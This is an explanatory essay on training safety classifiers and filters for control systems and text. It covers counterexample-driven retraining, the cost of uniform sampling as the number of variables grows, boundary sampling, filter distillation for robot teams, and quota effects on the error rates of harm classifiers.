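After 5 to 10 rounds, tests on the nerve cell, quadcopter and helicopter found no misses and slightly more false alarms. The true share of misses could still be about 3 in 10,000, since each test covered only 10,000 states. For the engine, the search kept finding about 70 misses per round. After 150 rounds, misses had fallen from 33 to 15 per 10,000 test states, while false alarms had risen from 48 to 289, or about 13 extra false alarms for each miss avoided.

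Lowering the engine classifier's threshold from 0.5 to 0.34 avoided some of the misses while adding fewer false alarms for each one avoided. It reduced misses from 33 to 21 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, which implies about 22 more false alarms, or roughly two per avoided miss. Lowering the threshold far enough to reach 15 misses would probably have added more false alarms per avoided miss.

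Retraining expands the region of states that the classifier flags until the region includes the known misses, which makes the classifier more cautious. Training on the false alarms from the search could limit this expansion, but the researchers discard them and don't report a version that keeps them.

### When the misses vanish

Phan and colleagues prove that repeated rounds will, with high probability, eliminate all misses under two conditions:

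- After every round, the classifier gets all the dangerous training states right, and false alarms make up no larger a share of the training states than of unseen states.
- The search always finds a miss if one exists.

The proof uses a general bound on how much worse a classifier can do on unseen examples than on its training examples:

misses (unseen) + false alarms (unseen) ≤ misses (training) + false alarms (training) + f(m)

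Each term is a share of all states, and f(m) shrinks to zero as the number of training states, m, grows. The first condition makes the training misses zero and the training false alarms no larger than the unseen ones, so misses (unseen) ≤ f(m). The search keeps adding states as long as any misses remain, by the second condition, so m keeps growing.

This argument has a gap because the bound assumes that the training states are drawn at random from the same distribution as the unseen ones, but the search adds states because the classifier gets them wrong. Retraining on uncertain states invalidates a statistical guarantee for the same reason in *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability* (2021), a follow-up for machines with noisy sensors, although performance in the tests still improved slightly.

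The theorem also sets no limit on false alarms. A classifier that flagged every state would satisfy both conditions.

A genetic algorithm can overlook misses, so it can't guarantee the second condition. In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) use a search that can give such a guarantee for the related task of proving that a machine always settles into a resting position. A network assigns each state a number, rather like its energy, which must be zero at rest and positive elsewhere, and must fall as the machine moves. The network's output is linear within each of many regions. A program checks every region and returns a counterexample if one exists, and the network then trains on it. But Yarbrough and colleagues prove that this checking problem is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

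### The cost of evenness

Nearly all the labels in a uniform sample can fall on states that never occur. Suppose each variable describing a machine stays within the middle half of its range during use. The table shows how many of a million uniform labels would fall in that region. The last column shows how many points a regular grid would need with only ten values per variable.

| Variables | Share of states in the region | Labels in the region | Grid points |
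|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (pendulum) | 25% | 250,000 | 100 |
| 7 (quadcopter) | 0.8% | 7,800 | 10 million |
| 29 (helicopter) | 0.0000002% | 0.002 | 10²⁹ |

With 29 variables, a million evenly sampled labels would almost certainly include none from the region in use. A classifier could misclassify every state in that region and still score almost 100% on an evenly sampled test.

Finer grids quickly become impractical as the number of variables grows. With 101 values per variable, two variables need 10,201 points and six need more than a trillion, according to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026). A robot arm with three joints has six variables, a position and a speed for each joint. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) puts the practical limit for grid calculations at about six variables on standard hardware. Its five-variable example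 uses a grid of 159 million points.

Neural networks need far fewer labels than a grid because they can generalise between points. With 20,000 labels, Phan and colleagues' helicopter classifier correctly classified 98.5% of uniformly sampled test states, compared with 67% for copying the label of the nearest training state. Increasing the training set to a million states reduced misses from 84 to 4 per 10,000. The network generalised well across the whole space, but a uniform test doesn't measure how well it did in the tiny part that a helicopter uses.

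### Labels near the boundary

Many uniformly sampled states are also uninformative because they lie far from the boundary between safe and dangerous states. In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026) trained a filter that corrects a racing driver's steering and acceleration to keep the car on the track. They compared two ways of choosing 60% of the training states. One sampled states uniformly near the boundary. The other started from moments when the car touches the track's edge while moving parallel to it, then calculated backwards how the car could have got there. This produces states from which the car only just stays on the track.

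Drawing training states uniformly made the filter treat some dangerous states as safe. With a small network and a short training run, using the barely safe states reduced the failure rate from 66% to 30%. With a larger network, the rate fell only from 50% to 45%, and longer training also narrowed the gap. The car was too complex for the researchers to calculate its true safe region, so they judged the shape of each filter's safe region against that of a larger network with more training.

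Uniform sampling can still guard against gaps left by more targeted sampling. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) draws 30% of its training states uniformly, 30% from near targets and obstacles, and 40% from near the current estimate of the safety boundary. The last group shifts as the model learns, much as in active learning.

### Asking a filter about collisions that never happen

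A safety filter can keep dangerous states out of the training data. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, trained teams of robots to cross a shared space while a filter corrected any action that might cause a collision. They wanted to remove the filter after training because its calculations take longer as the team grows. But the robots had rarely been close to a collision, so their policy had little chance to learn what to do when they were.

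The solution, off-support safety-filter distillation, trains the policy to copy the filter's answers, including in states outside the recorded data:

1. The robots practise with the filter on, and the program records the states they visit and their corrected actions.
2. At each training update, the program assembles 256 more states. In 40% of them, it places robots close to an obstacle, a wall or one another and heading towards it. Another 30% are visited states, and the remaining 30% are visited states with random changes.
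3. The filter calculates a safe action for each state, and the policy learns to copy it. No robot has to enter the state.

The table shows simulated results without the filter. All the policies had trained with three robots and four obstacles. The test with 16 robots had two obstacles.

| Training | 3 robots: runs with a collision | 3 robots: goals reached | 16 robots: runs with a collision | 16 robots: goals reached |
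|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visited states only | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Visited states and filter queries | 0.0% | 93.4% | 7.0% | 99.6% |
| Filter queries only | 0.0% | 93.2% | 2.0% | 92.6% |

The queries clearly made the robots safer, but with three robots they also left more goals unreached. Even with the filter on, the three robots reached only about 95% of goals. The robots' policy is not a classifier and so has no false-alarm rate, but unreached goals are a similar downside of caution.

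The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the synthetic states, because 60% of the queries started from visited states. The version without queries also lacked a penalty for breaking the filter's rules. In tests with small real drones, 17 of 18 flights had no collisions. In the other flight, two drones touched when they met in a narrow gap.

Gadipudi and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the probability of a collision. They assume that the robots visit no region more than C times as often as the queries sample it, and the limit grows in proportion to C. C is therefore the largest importance weight any state would need. For uniform labels in the earlier example, C would be at least 4 with two variables, 128 with seven and 537 million with 29. The proof applies to robots that can change velocity instantly. The robots in the table can't, so the researchers judged their safety from measurements.

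### No even sample of text

A pendulum's state consists of two numbers with known limits, so people can easily agree on what counts as an even sample. Text has no comparable scale. If every string of letters were equally likely, almost every sample would be gibberish. An even sample of meaningful text depends on how its builder divides up the possibilities. Equal numbers per language would give Welsh as many examples as English, and splitting violence into five categories would give it five times the weight of a subject with one category. Also, no simulator can calculate whether a text is harmful.

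Builders therefore use quotas by topic, language or harm category, or generate text from a list of subjects, as Anthropic did. Quotas also multiply with each added dimension. Thirteen harm categories, 20 languages, five formats and two labels make 2,600 combinations. At 100 examples each, the total is 260,000, three times the size of WildGuard's training set. The examples within each combination still depend on who or what wrote them.

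Quotas also affect the error rates. Suppose 10% of real requests about weapons are harmful but only 0.1% of those about cooking, and a builder collects equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples for each topic. If the examples are otherwise typical, a real request that scores 0.5 has a 10% chance of being harmful if it is about weapons and a 0.1% chance if it is about cooking. By using a threshold of 0.5 for both topics, the builder would in effect count a miss as 9 times as bad as a false alarm for weapons and 999 times as bad for cooking. The builder could correct the scores using each topic's base rate, but would need a random sample of real requests to estimate those rates.
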